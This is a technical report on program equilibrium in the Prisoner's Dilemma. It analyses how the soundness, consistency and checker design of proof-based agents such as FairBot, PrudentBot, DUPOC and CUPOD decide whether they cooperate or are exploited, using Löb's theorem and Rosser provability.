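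5. The FairBot with PA+1 finds that proof and cooperates.

Step 2 reaches the true conclusion that the FairBot with PA+1 cooperates, but it does so from the false premise that PA+1 proves every sentence. The FairBot with PA+1 cooperates only because of step 5. If PA is sound, PA+1 is consistent, so it doesn't prove every sentence. The same kind of mistake can lead the FairBot with PA+¬Con(PA) to cooperate with a program that defects.

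Contradictory systems can cooperate without this mistake. Let U be the earlier system that adds to PA the false axiom "PA is not Σ1-sound", and let V be PA plus the true axiom "PA is Σ1-sound". U and V contradict each other, but U proves no false Σ1 sentence, so it can't prove that V is inconsistent, which the shortcut requires. Their FairBots still cooperate, because PA is a base theory for both.

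### Every pairing of four systems

The table shows the result for each pair of FairBots, each using one of four proof systems. Barasz and colleagues give only one example, so the table was worked out for this report, as were the unsourced examples below. Every pair ends in mutual cooperation. "Löb" marks pairs whose proof uses Löb's theorem, and "direct" marks those with a shorter proof.

| | PA | PA+1 | PA+¬Con(PA) | PA plus "0 = 1" |
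|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PA** | C, C (Löb) | C, C (Löb) | C, C (direct) | C, C (direct) |
| **PA+1** | C, C (Löb) | C, C (Löb) | C, C (direct) | C, C (direct) |
| **PA+¬Con(PA)** | C, C (direct) | C, C (direct) | C, C (direct) | C, C (direct) |
| **PA plus "0 = 1"** | C, C (direct) | C, C (direct) | C, C (direct) | C, C (direct) |

The base-theory argument covers all sixteen cells, since each system contains PA and PA can prove it. The bottom row is easy to derive without it:

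1. PA proves that 0 and 1 are different. With "0 = 1" as an extra axiom, the checker therefore accepts a short proof of any sentence at all.
2. This includes the sentence "the opponent cooperates with me", whoever the opponent is. So this FairBot always cooperates.
3. One can write the short proof out in full, so PA proves that the checker accepts it and that this FairBot cooperates.
4. The opponent's system contains PA, so it proves this too, and the opponent cooperates.

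An inconsistent FairBot is in effect a CooperateBot that goes through the motions of checking a proof.

The row for PA+¬Con(PA) works like the example with PA+1, because this system "proves" that every system containing PA is inconsistent, including itself. It therefore proves □φ for every φ, where □ stands for its own provability, although it doesn't prove every φ. This violates what *The provability logic of all provability predicates* (2022) calls the Kreisel condition, that a system should prove φ exactly when it proves that φ is provable. The standard way of expressing provability doesn't always satisfy this condition.

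Of the ten pairings in the table, only the three in which both systems are sound (PA against itself, PA+1 against itself, and PA against PA+1) rely on Löb's theorem. So unsoundness doesn't prevent mutual cooperation in the table's examples. If anything, it makes cooperation easier to prove, which is a good reason not to judge a checker by whether its FairBot cooperates with other FairBots.

### Checkers that accept too much

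A faulty checker may not correspond to any sensible proof system. Suppose a programmer writes a checker for PA and mistakenly adds a rule that allows inferring P from "if P then Q" and Q. The checker then accepts proofs of every sentence P, because PA proves both "if P then 0 = 0" and 0 = 0, and the bad rule gives P. The FairBot with this checker behaves like the one in the bottom row of the table.

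Other mistakes do less damage. A checker might work correctly except that it accepts every text as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. The sentences it accepts might not even be closed under logic, because it could accept Goldbach's conjecture and still reject a proof of some simple consequence. The argument still works, because line 2 only requires the checker to accept PA's proofs of the relevant sentence.

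Whether PA can prove this depends on how the programmer wrote the checker. The easiest case is a checker with the form

```
accept if PA_check(text, sentence) or extra_check(text, sentence)
```

because PA can see from the "or" that every valid proof gets through, without knowing anything about the sentences that the second part lets in. It does have to know that the second part always halts. FairBot tries the texts one after another, so if `extra_check` ran forever on an early text, FairBot would never reach the valid proof further down the list.

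### Checkers that reject valid proofs

A checker can harmlessly reject some valid proofs. For example, it might reject every proof with an even number of lines. Anyone with such a proof can repeat a line to make the number odd, so the checker still accepts some proof of every theorem, and PA can prove this.

A checker can also reject all proofs of most theorems, because line 2 only requires FairBot 1 to accept a proof of B if PA proves B, and FairBot 2 to accept a proof of A if PA proves A. For example, FairBot 1's checker could reject every text that doesn't end in a sentence of the form "X cooperates with FairBot 1", since FairBot 1 only looks for proofs of sentences of that form.

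In some cases, even a much weaker proof system is enough. Let FairBot 1 use Robinson arithmetic and let FairBot 2 use PA. Robinson arithmetic can't prove many of PA's theorems, but it proves every true Σ1 sentence, and PA can prove that it does. This gives another route to cooperation:

1. If PA proves A, FairBot 2 cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B is true, Robinson arithmetic proves it, because B is a Σ1 sentence. So FairBot 1 cooperates, and A is true.
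3. PA can carry out both of these steps, so it proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, it proves A.
4. FairBot 2 finds the proof of A and cooperates. This makes B true, so Robinson arithmetic proves it, and FairBot 1 cooperates too.

The base-theory condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, at least with PA as the base theory.

If both FairBots use Robinson arithmetic, this argument stops at step 1, because neither program would respond to a proof of A in PA. PA can still conclude from step 2 and its mirror image that the two programs make the same move, but this does not settle which move. The move they make may depend on how much Robinson arithmetic can prove about their code.

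### Why the inclusion has to be provable

The third condition matters because it isn't enough for the checkers to accept all of PA's proofs, as the following program, ExceptionBot, shows.

ExceptionBot is a FairBot with an ordinary PA checker, except that the checker rejects every text offered as a proof of one particular sentence, H. This is the sentence "ExceptionBot cooperates with ExceptionBot". When ExceptionBot plays against a copy of itself:

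1. Each copy looks for a proof of H. The checker never accepts one, so both copies defect.
2. PA can read the exception in the code, so it proves that they defect. In other words, PA refutes H.
3. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove H as well. So there is no valid proof of H.

By step 3, the exception never changes what the checker accepts. An ordinary PA checker would also reject every text as a proof of H, because no text proves H. Yet two ordinary FairBots cooperate, while two ExceptionBots defect.

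H is a sentence about ExceptionBot's code, which explains the apparent paradox. If the programmer deletes the exception, the program changes, and "this program cooperates with a copy of itself" becomes a different sentence, one that PA does prove.

The argument fails at line 2. For ExceptionBot, that line would be □H → □′H, where □′H means that the checker with the exception accepts H. This implication is true, since PA doesn't prove H. But PA refutes □′H, so a proof of the implication in PA would give a proof of ¬□H, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

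Barasz and colleagues' general results have the same requirement. They prove that agents such as FairBot and PrudentBot respond only to what their opponents do, not to how the opponents' code looks. In that theorem, two opponents that make the same move against every program count as behaving alike only if PA proves that they do.

### When the first proof decides

ExceptionBot is artificial, but the same problem comes up in a more natural design. PA can't prove that an ordinary FairBot defects against DefectBot, which is awkward for a program like PrudentBot that checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. An obvious repair is to search for both kinds of proof at once:

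```
FirstProofBot(X):
    for each text, in order:
        if it is a proof of "X(FirstProofBot) = C":
            return C
        if it is a proof of "X(FirstProofBot) = D":
            return D
```

A practical version would also have a proof budget and a default move in case it finds neither proof. Against DefectBot, the program soon finds the short proof that DefectBot defects, and returns D. The whole run is finite, so PA can prove that it happens, and there is no need for PA+1 or for a proof that a search fails.

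However, the repair breaks the argument for cooperation when FirstProofBot plays a copy of itself. Suppose there is a proof that FirstProofBot cooperates with its copy. An ordinary FairBot would find the corresponding proof and act on it, but FirstProofBot acts on its proof only if no proof of defection comes earlier in the list. If PA is sound, there is no such proof of defection, but a proof in PA can't assume that PA is sound. The usual step from "there is a proof that both cooperate" to "both cooperate" is therefore unavailable in PA. The corresponding argument for mutual defection fails at the same step.

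FirstProofBot's behavior can depend on the order of its search. Suppose it first looks only for proofs of cooperation, up to some length N, and then looks for proofs of either cooperation or defection. In the first stage, it acts like a FairBot with a limit on proof length. If N is large enough, the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that a proof of cooperation exists within that limit, so the two copies cooperate before the second stage begins. If FirstProofBot instead starts by looking only for proofs of defection, the same theorem implies that the two copies defect.

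*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) proves both results for programs that have only the first stage. One program, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), needs a proof to cooperate, and the other, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), needs a proof to defect. With a large enough budget, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect.

PA can be consistent and still prove that FirstProofBot cooperates with its copy under one search order and defects under another. Changing the search order changes the program, so the two proofs are about different sentences.

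An early search for cooperation also keeps the advantage that motivated the design, which is that PA can prove the program defects against DefectBot. The proof has to cover a longer run, but it still exists because the first stage is finite.

The order in which an ordinary FairBot searches through proofs doesn't affect whether it cooperates, because only a proof of cooperation counts and the search just has to reach one. Critch and colleagues note that the bounded version of Löb's theorem doesn't use the order either. If both DUPOCs happened to try the proof of their own cooperation first, they would cooperate in a tiny fraction of a second.

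If FirstProofBot doesn't look for either kind of proof first, Löb's theorem alone doesn't settle what it does against a copy.

### The connection to Rosser

FirstProofBot's test is essentially Rosser's definition of provability, since an earlier proof of the opposite cancels a proof. Logicians have a notation for such comparisons. Kurahashi (2021), in *Some observations on the FGH theorem*, writes φ ≺ ψ for two sentences that each say that some number passes a test. It means that some number passes φ's test and that no number up to and including it passes ψ's. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself if □A, and FirstProofBot does so if □A ≺ □¬A, where A is the sentence that the copy cooperates. (This ignores ties, which can't occur if each text proves only its last line.)

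The usual proof of Löb's theorem doesn't work for Rosser's definition because the proof uses both condition 2 (□ distributes over implication) and condition 3 (whatever is provable is provably provable). According to *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019), no definition of this kind satisfies both.

Which of the two conditions fails depends on the details of the Rosser predicate. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) reports that Guaspari and Solovay constructed one for which both conditions fail, while Arai constructed one that satisfies condition 2 and another that satisfies condition 3. So a programmer who says only that a checker "looks for proofs in PA, and the first one counts" leaves out details that can affect the result.

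### Mirror images

The wording of a proof system also matters when DUPOC plays against CUPOD and both have the same budget. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but left this as an open problem.

Swapping C and D everywhere in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD, but as Critch and colleagues point out, the swap doesn't change the proof checker. For all anyone knows, the shortest proof that a program cooperates could fit within the budget while the shortest proof of the same sentence with C and D swapped doesn't. Symmetry therefore doesn't establish that the two programs make opposite moves against each other. If they did, DUPOC would be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector if its proof system is sound.

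Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by choosing a proof system for which the swap does work. Its axiom about the two action constants doesn't specify which of them is 0 and which is 1. Two details make the symmetry exact:

- **The axiom appears in both orders.** If someone swaps the two constants throughout a proof, each use of the axiom turns into its other version, which is also an axiom. The result is a valid proof of the same length.
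- **The names of programs contain the constants.** A sentence about a program has to refer to it somehow. If it used a plain code number, swapping the constants would leave the number unchanged, and the sentence would still be about the original program. Duclaux and colleagues construct the names so that the swap turns the name of DUPOC into the name of CUPOD.

Every proof then has a mirror image of equal length, so DUPOC's search succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does. The two programs make opposite moves, and the conjecture holds for every budget.

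The result is proved only for this system. A system with only one version of the axiom would have the same theorems, because each version follows from the other by elementary logic. But a swapped proof would need a few extra steps and might exceed the budget, so the argument wouldn't apply as it stands, though the outcome might be the same.

The same symmetry also determines the outcome of a game between FirstProofBot and its mirror image. Suppose FirstProofBot has a proof budget, defects by default, and searches one proof length at a time, checking for cooperation before defection at each length. Its mirror image checks for defection first and cooperates by default. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, the two programs must make opposite moves. If either found a proof of the other's move, it would make that move too, and since the system is sound, the proof would be correct and the moves would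 match. So neither finds a proof, and both make their default moves, with FirstProofBot defecting and its mirror image cooperating.

### Henkin's question

When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, PA proves that the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to its own provability. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence of this kind is provable in PA or independent, meaning that PA neither proves nor refutes it. Löb proved his theorem in his 1955 paper "Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin".

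Georg Kreisel had already answered the question in 1953. According to Visser, Kreisel showed that the answer depends on the provability predicate by constructing versions that gave different answers. ExceptionBot is a simple example of how this can happen. The sentence H is equivalent to "ExceptionBot's checker accepts a proof of H", and the checker accepts proofs of exactly the theorems of PA, but PA refutes H. Löb found natural conditions on the predicate under which such a sentence is provable.

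Kreisel later went to the opposite extreme, arguing that a formula isn't a sensible provability predicate unless the system can verify conditions like Löb's. Visser speculates that Kreisel had come to see his 1953 answer as a methodological blunder. Visser doesn't find the later position convincing. Kreisel used it to dismiss consistency statements in very weak theories as meaningless, but Visser replies that such a statement can get its meaning from a stronger theory or from the natural numbers.

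This dispute matters less for programs than for logicians, because ExceptionBot defects against its copy whether or not anyone agrees that its checker "really" expresses provability. In practice, the question is whether a base theory can prove that the checker accepts what it should.

A similar question arises for sentences that are equivalent to their own unprovability in Rosser's sense. Can PA prove that all such sentences are equivalent to each other? Guaspari and Solovay showed in 1979 that this question too has no single answer, because it depends on the choice of Rosser predicate. Kreisel told Visser he thought there might well be further conditions that would settle it, as Löb's conditions had settled Henkin's question, but most specialists disagree.

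## What soundness protects against: cooperating with a defector

FairBot cooperates only if its checker accepts a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. If its proof system is sound, everything the system proves is true, so no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

The checker only establishes that a proof exists. Inferring the opponent's actual move from that proof requires soundness. Two FairBots can cooperate without soundness because finding a proof causes each to cooperate. But DefectBot would defect even if there were a proof that it cooperates.

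The main papers explicitly assume soundness. Barasz and colleagues call FairBot unexploitable "presuming that Peano Arithmetic is sound", and they assume the same for PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues assume a sound checker for DUPOC, the FairBot with a proof budget. Duclaux and colleagues write, "Throughout, we assume that S is sound", where S is their version of Peano Arithmetic with two action constants.

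Duclaux and colleagues later prove the assumption. The natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms, and they also satisfy the extra axiom if the constants for C and D stand for 0 and 1, respectively. S can't prove its own soundness, because by Gödel's theorem it can't even prove its own consistency. Their proof is in Lean, whose logic is much stronger than PA. That won't reassure anyone who doubts PA, since they would have at least as much reason to doubt Lean.

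### Whose system has to be sound

The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's proof system, so a FairBot with a sound system is safe even if its opponent uses PA plus "0 = 1" or no proofs at all. The opponent's false axioms don't make FairBot's proofs unsound, because FairBot only proves statements like "the opponent's checker accepts this text", which can be true even if the last line of the text is false. The argument does assume that the code FairBot reads is the code its opponent runs.

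If an agent uses several proof systems, they don't all have to be sound. PrudentBot uses PA to prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and PA+1 to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Its safety depends only on the soundness of PA. If an inconsistent system replaced PA+1, the check about DefectBot would always succeed, and PrudentBot would behave like FairBot. It would miss the payoff of 3 against CooperateBot, but no opponent could exploit it.

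A sound proof system also doesn't protect an agent that bases its decision on the wrong statement. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. An opponent can exploit JustBot by comparing source code and cooperating only with FairBot. PA correctly proves that this opponent cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates. The opponent defects because JustBot's source code isn't FairBot's.

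Soundness can also protect programs that prove a different sentence from FairBot's. CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Conditionals like this caused trouble for the agents that compared their actions, because a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. CIMCIC avoids this problem because it cooperates once it finds a proof, which makes the "if" part true. If its proof system is sound, the opponent must then cooperate as well.

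### Against opponents that halt, consistency is enough

The safety proof uses soundness only for sentences of the form "X cooperates with FairBot", so how much soundness FairBot needs depends on what its opponents can do.

Take an opponent X that halts and outputs D, and a FairBot whose system contains PA:

1. "X outputs D on reading FairBot" is a true Σ1 sentence, so the system proves it.
2. The system also proves that X has only one output, so it refutes "X cooperates with FairBot".
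3. If the system is consistent, it doesn't prove "X cooperates with FairBot" as well.
4. FairBot's search fails, and it defects.

So a FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA) is safe against every opponent that halts, even though ¬Con(PA) is false. An inconsistent FairBot is not, because it cooperates with DefectBot, which halts immediately. Consistency is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a FairBot to be safe against opponents that halt.

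Duclaux and colleagues only allow programs that halt against one another. In their setting, the assumption that S is sound is stronger than unexploitability requires. If they added the false axiom ¬Con(PA) to S, DUPOC would still be unexploitable.

CIMCIC also needs only a consistent proof system when its opponent halts. If it cooperated with a defector, its system would prove that CIMCIC cooperates and that the opponent defects, because both are true Σ1 sentences. The system would also have proved "if CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent cooperates", so it would be inconsistent.

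### An opponent that waits for a contradiction

An opponent can also defect by never halting, if the rules count a missing answer as D. An unbounded FairBot without an oracle does this against DefectBot, since its search for a proof never ends.

The simplest program that takes advantage of this cooperates only if it finds a contradiction in PA:

```
ContradictionBot(X):
    for each text, in order:
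        if it is a proof of "0 = 1" in PA:
            return C
```

This example and the derivations around it that name no source are original here and don't come from the literature. Suppose ContradictionBot plays a FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA):

1. PA+¬Con(PA) has the axiom that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.
2. It also proves that if there is such a proof, ContradictionBot's loop reaches one and returns C.
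3. It therefore proves that ContradictionBot cooperates.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.
5. PA is consistent, so ContradictionBot searches forever, which counts as defection.

FairBot gets 0 and ContradictionBot gets 3. A FairBot that uses plain PA defects against ContradictionBot, assuming PA is Σ1-sound, because it would cooperate only if PA proved its own inconsistency.

The consistency argument fails at its first step. There is no finished run that ends in D, so "ContradictionBot never outputs C" isn't a Σ1 sentence, and the system may fail to prove it. PA+¬Con(PA) proves that ContradictionBot eventually returns C, and also proves, for each particular number of steps, that it hasn't done so by then. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* defines a property, 1-consistency, that rules out this combination. A system is 1-consistent if, for every mechanically checkable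 property, it doesn't both prove that some number has the property and prove, for each particular number, that this number lacks it. For systems that contain PA, 1-consistency is equivalent to Σ1-soundness.

Σ1-soundness is enough to protect FairBot against any program, whether or not it halts. "X cooperates with FairBot" is a Σ1 sentence, and a Σ1-sound system proves no false Σ1 sentences.

Σ1-soundness is also necessary. Suppose FairBot's system proves a false Σ1 sentence, "some number passes test t". Then anyone can write a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returns C as soon as a number passes. FairBot's system proves that this program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the program runs forever because no number passes. The program doesn't need to read FairBot's code. ContradictionBot is the special case where a number passes t if it codes a proof of 0 = 1.

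The literature already contains one opponent of this kind, TrollBot, which Barasz and colleagues use for another purpose, to show that no agent in their class does best against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise defects. A FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA) defects against DefectBot. Since PA is sound, it doesn't prove that this FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects. But PA+¬Con(PA) proves that PA proves everything, including that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot therefore concludes that TrollBot will cooperate, and cooperates while TrollBot defects.

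A deadline would solve the problem. If an answer counts only when it comes within a fixed number of steps, FairBot can look for a proof that the opponent returns C *within that number of steps*. A finite calculation settles whether the opponent does, so consistency is again enough.

### Opponents that aren't programs

An agent with an oracle can cooperate *because* a search fails, which an ordinary program can't do. The claim that it cooperates may then combine several Σ1 sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Is Σ1-soundness still enough?

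*Yet More Modal Combat*, a forum post about an agent with two proof systems, requires that none of the systems ever proves a false statement, but its author suspects that a weaker condition would do. A commenter suggests Δ2-soundness, which means that a system proves no false sentences within a class that includes these combinations.

This follows from Σ1-soundness. Assadi and Salehi (2020) give the general argument in *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences*. For example, suppose a Σ1-sound system proves "search 1 succeeds or search 2 fails". For each number n, it then also proves "search 1 succeeds or search 2 has not succeeded after n steps". Each of these is a Σ1 sentence, so each is true. If search 1 fails, then search 2 has not succeeded after any number of steps, so it fails too. The original sentence is therefore true.

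Barasz and colleagues define agents even more broadly. In their proofs, an agent is a formula of arithmetic, which cooperates if the formula is true and defects if it is false. It doesn't have to be something a computer could run, even with an oracle. If FairBot's system proves any false sentence, that sentence is an agent that exploits FairBot. Under this definition, FairBot is unexploitable only if its system is fully sound, so they assume no more soundness than they need.

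The system U from earlier shows the difference. It adds to PA the false axiom "PA is not Σ1-sound" but proves no false Σ1 sentence, so no program can exploit a FairBot that uses it. However, the false axiom is an agent in the broad sense, and it does exploit the FairBot. The table gives the result for each type of system, with FairBot's move first. D also stands for a program that never halts and for a false formula.

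| FairBot's system | Against DefectBot | Against ContradictionBot | Against the formula "PA is not Σ1-sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, PA+1 and so on | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| U | D, D | D, D | C, D |
| PA+¬Con(PA) | D, D | C, D | C, D |
| PA plus "0 = 1" | C, D | C, D | C, D |

There are infinitely many levels of soundness between U and PA. A Σn sentence begins with n alternating blocks of "there is" and "for every", starting with "there is". Assadi and Salehi point out that for each n, some systems are sound for Σn sentences but not for Σ(n+1) sentences. But soundness above Σ1 doesn't matter for actual programs.

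### The effect on equilibrium

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get more by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. Two FairBots with sound proof systems are in equilibrium because each player already gets 2 and can't get more by switching. If the remaining FairBot cooperates with the new program, the new program must be cooperating too and gets 2. If the FairBot defects, the new program gets at most 1.

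An inconsistent FairBot cooperates with everyone, just like CooperateBot, as the pairings in the last section showed. When it plays a sound FairBot, both players still cooperate and get 2 each. But the player with the sound FairBot could get 3 by submitting DefectBot instead, so the pair isn't an equilibrium. Submitting PrudentBot would also get 3, and the player wouldn't need to know in advance that the opponent's system was inconsistent.

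So each player's sound system removes the *other* player's reason to switch. Two FairBots that use PA+¬Con(PA) are in equilibrium if players can only submit programs that halt. Otherwise, either player can gain by switching to ContradictionBot.

A population of FairBots can include some inconsistent ones without giving DefectBot an advantage. Suppose that programs meet at random, and that a share p of them are sound FairBots and the rest are inconsistent ones. They all cooperate with each other and get 2. A DefectBot that joins them gets 1 from each sound FairBot and 3 from each inconsistent one, for an average of 3 − 2p. This is more than 2 only if fewer than half of the FairBots are sound.

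Duclaux and colleagues found something similar when they computed all the equilibria for a library of eight programs, allowing players to randomize between programs. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players submitted DUPOC with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appeared in all of these equilibria. The researchers also simulated populations where the more successful programs spread. DUPOC sometimes took over completely, but more often it survived alongside CooperateBot and a version of tit-for-tat. An inconsistent DUPOC plays like CooperateBot, so it could presumably survive in such a population too, protected by the programs that punish defectors.

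### A match that soundness decides

In the examples so far, FairBot was exploited when it would otherwise have been safe, because an unsound proof system let it prove that a defector would cooperate. CUPOD cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. When it plays DUPOC, neither program has a fixed move, and which one cooperates depends on whether the proof system is sound.

DUPOC looks for a proof of the sentence A, "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC", and CUPOD looks for a proof of its mirror image B, "DUPOC defects against CUPOD". With equal budgets and the symmetric proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, either both searches succeed or both fail:

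- **Both succeed.** DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. But then A and B are both false, and the system has proved two false sentences.
- **Both fail.** DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. A and B are both true, but neither has a proof that fits in the budget.

Symmetry alone allows both (C, D) and (D, C). Soundness rules out (C, D), so the outcome is (D, C) for every budget, with DUPOC getting 3 and CUPOD getting 0.

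A is much like Gödel's unprovable sentence, because it is true only if it has no proof within the budget. The system does prove A, by checking every text that fits in the budget and confirming that none is a proof of A, but that proof is too long for DUPOC to find.

Suppose the system also has the axiom "0 = 1". The axiom doesn't mention either action, so the symmetry still holds and the programs still make opposite moves. But once the budget is large enough for a contradiction and the few lines that lead from it to A or B, both searches succeed. DUPOC then cooperates and CUPOD defects, so the outcome is (C, D). With a smaller budget, both searches may still fail, which gives (D, C) as before.

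The programs could also have different systems. If only CUPOD's is inconsistent, CUPOD always defects, and a sound DUPOC defects too. If only DUPOC's is inconsistent, DUPOC always cooperates. A sound CUPOD finds no proof that it defects and cooperates as well. With large enough budgets, these choices produce all four outcomes of the game. DUPOC's move comes first:

| | CUPOD's system is sound | CUPOD's system is inconsistent |
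|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC's system is sound** | D, C | D, D |
| **DUPOC's system is inconsistent** | C, C | C, D |

The choice of proof systems is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whichever system the other program has, DUPOC's owner gets 1 more with a sound system than with an inconsistent one, while CUPOD's owner gets 1 more with an inconsistent system. If both owners choose accordingly, both programs defect and each owner gets 1, although the opposite choices would have given them 2 each.

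### When a proof leads to defection

CUPOD's owner does not need a sound proof system, because CUPOD acts on proofs by defecting. Soundness, which protects DUPOC from its opponents, here protects the opponents from CUPOD. Critch and colleagues prove that CUPOD never exploits its opponent, again assuming a sound checker. If CUPOD defects, it has proved that the opponent defects, and soundness guarantees that the opponent does.

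That protection is easy to lose. DIMCID, another program from the same paper, defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough budget, it defects against every program. Leaving proof lengths aside, the argument is:

1. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects.
2. Then there is a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because the "if" part is false.
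3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects.
4. So if DIMCID provably defects, it does defect. By Löb's theorem, it provably defects.

The argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so DIMCID defects even against CooperateBot. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because the conditional DIMCID proves is true. CIMCIC was safe because finding the proof made the "if" part of its conditional true, whereas finding the proof makes the "if" part of DIMCID's conditional false. The result also settles what happens when DUPOC plays DIMCID, which Critch and colleagues had left open. DIMCID defects, so no sound system proves that it cooperates, and DUPOC therefore defects too.

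The agent in *Yet More Modal Combat* uses proofs for both purposes. It has a weak proof system, W, and a strong one. If W proves that the opponent cooperates, the agent defects. If only the strong system proves it, the agent cooperates. If neither does, it defects. This is meant to exploit opponents like CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove, while still cooperating with more careful agents. One commenter suggested calling the agent ExploitBot.

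With an inconsistent W, ExploitBot always defects, so two copies get 1 each. This is the opposite of what happened with FairBots, where an inconsistent system made cooperation certain. But the post's requirement that W never proves a falsehood is indeed stronger than necessary when both copies use the same W:

1. ExploitBot cooperates only if its search in W fails. So "the other copy cooperates" implies that W doesn't prove a certain sentence.
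2. If W is consistent, it can't prove that any sentence is unprovable in W, so it doesn't prove that the other copy cooperates. Both weak searches fail.
3. If the strong system proves that W is consistent, it can prove that both weak searches fail.
4. That leaves two FairBots with the strong system, and they cooperate by Löb's theorem.

W could even be PA+¬Con(PA), with PA+1 as the strong system, since PA+1 proves that PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent.

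Sound systems don't guarantee cooperation between ExploitBot and a FairBot. A commenter on the post noticed that the two defect against each other if W is PA and FairBot also uses PA. To prove that ExploitBot cooperates, PA would have to prove that a search for a PA proof fails, which it can't do if it is consistent.

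## What happens when one agent cannot verify the other's checker

When FairBot plays another FairBot, it reads code that contains a second proof checker. FairBot only has to prove that this checker accepts valid proofs, not that it rejects everything else.

Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its opponent" and B the sentence "the opponent cooperates with FairBot". FairBot needs a proof of B. When the opponent is also a FairBot, B is true if the opponent's checker accepts some text as a proof of A. So FairBot has to prove that if A has a valid proof, the opponent's checker will accept one, which is the base-theory condition again. If the checker also accepts invalid proofs of A, more texts can lead the opponent to cooperate.

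A passenger with a valid ticket is in a similar position at a station barrier. The barrier has to accept valid tickets, or the passenger misses the train. Whether it also lets forged tickets through is the railway's problem. The table shows who depends on what:

| | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| **FairBot's own checker** | lets FairBot find the proof that its opponent cooperates | protects FairBot from defectors |
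| **The opponent's checker** | makes the opponent respond to a proof that FairBot cooperates | protects the opponent from defectors |

FairBot can't always prove that its opponent's checker accepts valid proofs, even when the checker does. Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post about reasoning systems that rely on each other's proofs, points out that a program can still recognize some of the programs that behave like it. But whatever sound proof system FairBot uses, some checkers accept exactly the valid proofs of PA even though the system can't prove that they do.

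If FairBot finds no proof of B, it defects. An opponent with a sound system then finds no proof of A and defects too, so both players get 1 when they could have had 2. To avoid this loss, a programmer could add the missing claim to FairBot's system as an axiom.

### Assuming that the checker works

Suppose the new axiom is "the opponent's checker accepts a proof of every theorem of PA". If the axiom is true, a FairBot that uses PA plus this axiom has a sound proof system. The FairBot cooperates with the opponent and is as safe as before.

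Now let the opponent be RejectBot. Its code looks like FairBot's, but somewhere in its thousands of lines is a mistake, or a trick, that makes the checker reject every text. RejectBot therefore never cooperates. The FairBot with the extra axiom plays against it as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves A. Then PA also proves that A is provable.
2. FairBot's system contains PA and the new axiom, so it proves that RejectBot's checker accepts a proof of A. From this it proves B.
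3. FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates, which makes A true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A.
5. The supposition in step 1 is therefore correct, and FairBot does find a proof of B. It cooperates.

FairBot gets 0 and RejectBot gets 3. PA's proof of A is valid, and a correct checker would have accepted it. The only false step uses the axiom to infer that RejectBot's checker accepts it too. The same five steps apply to every opponent that the axiom covers, because none of the steps depends on what the checker actually does.

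If RejectBot stops after a fixed number of texts, PA can prove from its finite run that it defects. FairBot's system then proves both B and its negation, so the system is inconsistent and FairBot would also cooperate with DefectBot. If RejectBot searches forever, the system may remain consistent, but it isn't Σ1-sound.

A more cautious programmer might assume only that *if PA proves A, the opponent's checker accepts a proof of A*, which is all the five steps need. But this narrower claim can be true before the programmer adopts it and false afterwards. A plain FairBot with PA defects against RejectBot, so PA, being sound, doesn't prove that FairBot cooperates. The claim is therefore true, because its "if" part is false. But if the programmer adds the claim to FairBot's system, A becomes a sentence about a different program. PA proves the new A, RejectBot rejects the proof, and the claim is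 now false. So a programmer can't always add the claim safely, even after correctly finding it true.

A mathematical paper can leave an assumption unproved by making it a condition of the theorem. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* does this for games in which players attest that they will cooperate. Its main theorem covers Stag Hunts, where mutual cooperation is best for everyone but cooperating alone is risky. When a verified program handles the attestations, attesting cooperation is never worse than the alternative, provided that an attestation faithfully reflects what the player intends. The formalization includes one example that satisfies this condition and one that doesn't, which shows that the condition isn't trivially true. FairBot can't leave a condition open in the same way, because it has to output C or D.

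### PrudentBot's test

An opponent whose checker accepts invalid proofs does FairBot no harm, but FairBot misses the chance to exploit it. A FairBot whose proof system is inconsistent cooperates with everyone, so a player who defects against it gets a payoff of 3. To exploit this safely, a program needs evidence about whether the opponent's checker rejects invalid proofs.

PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues introduced, looks for such evidence:

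```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

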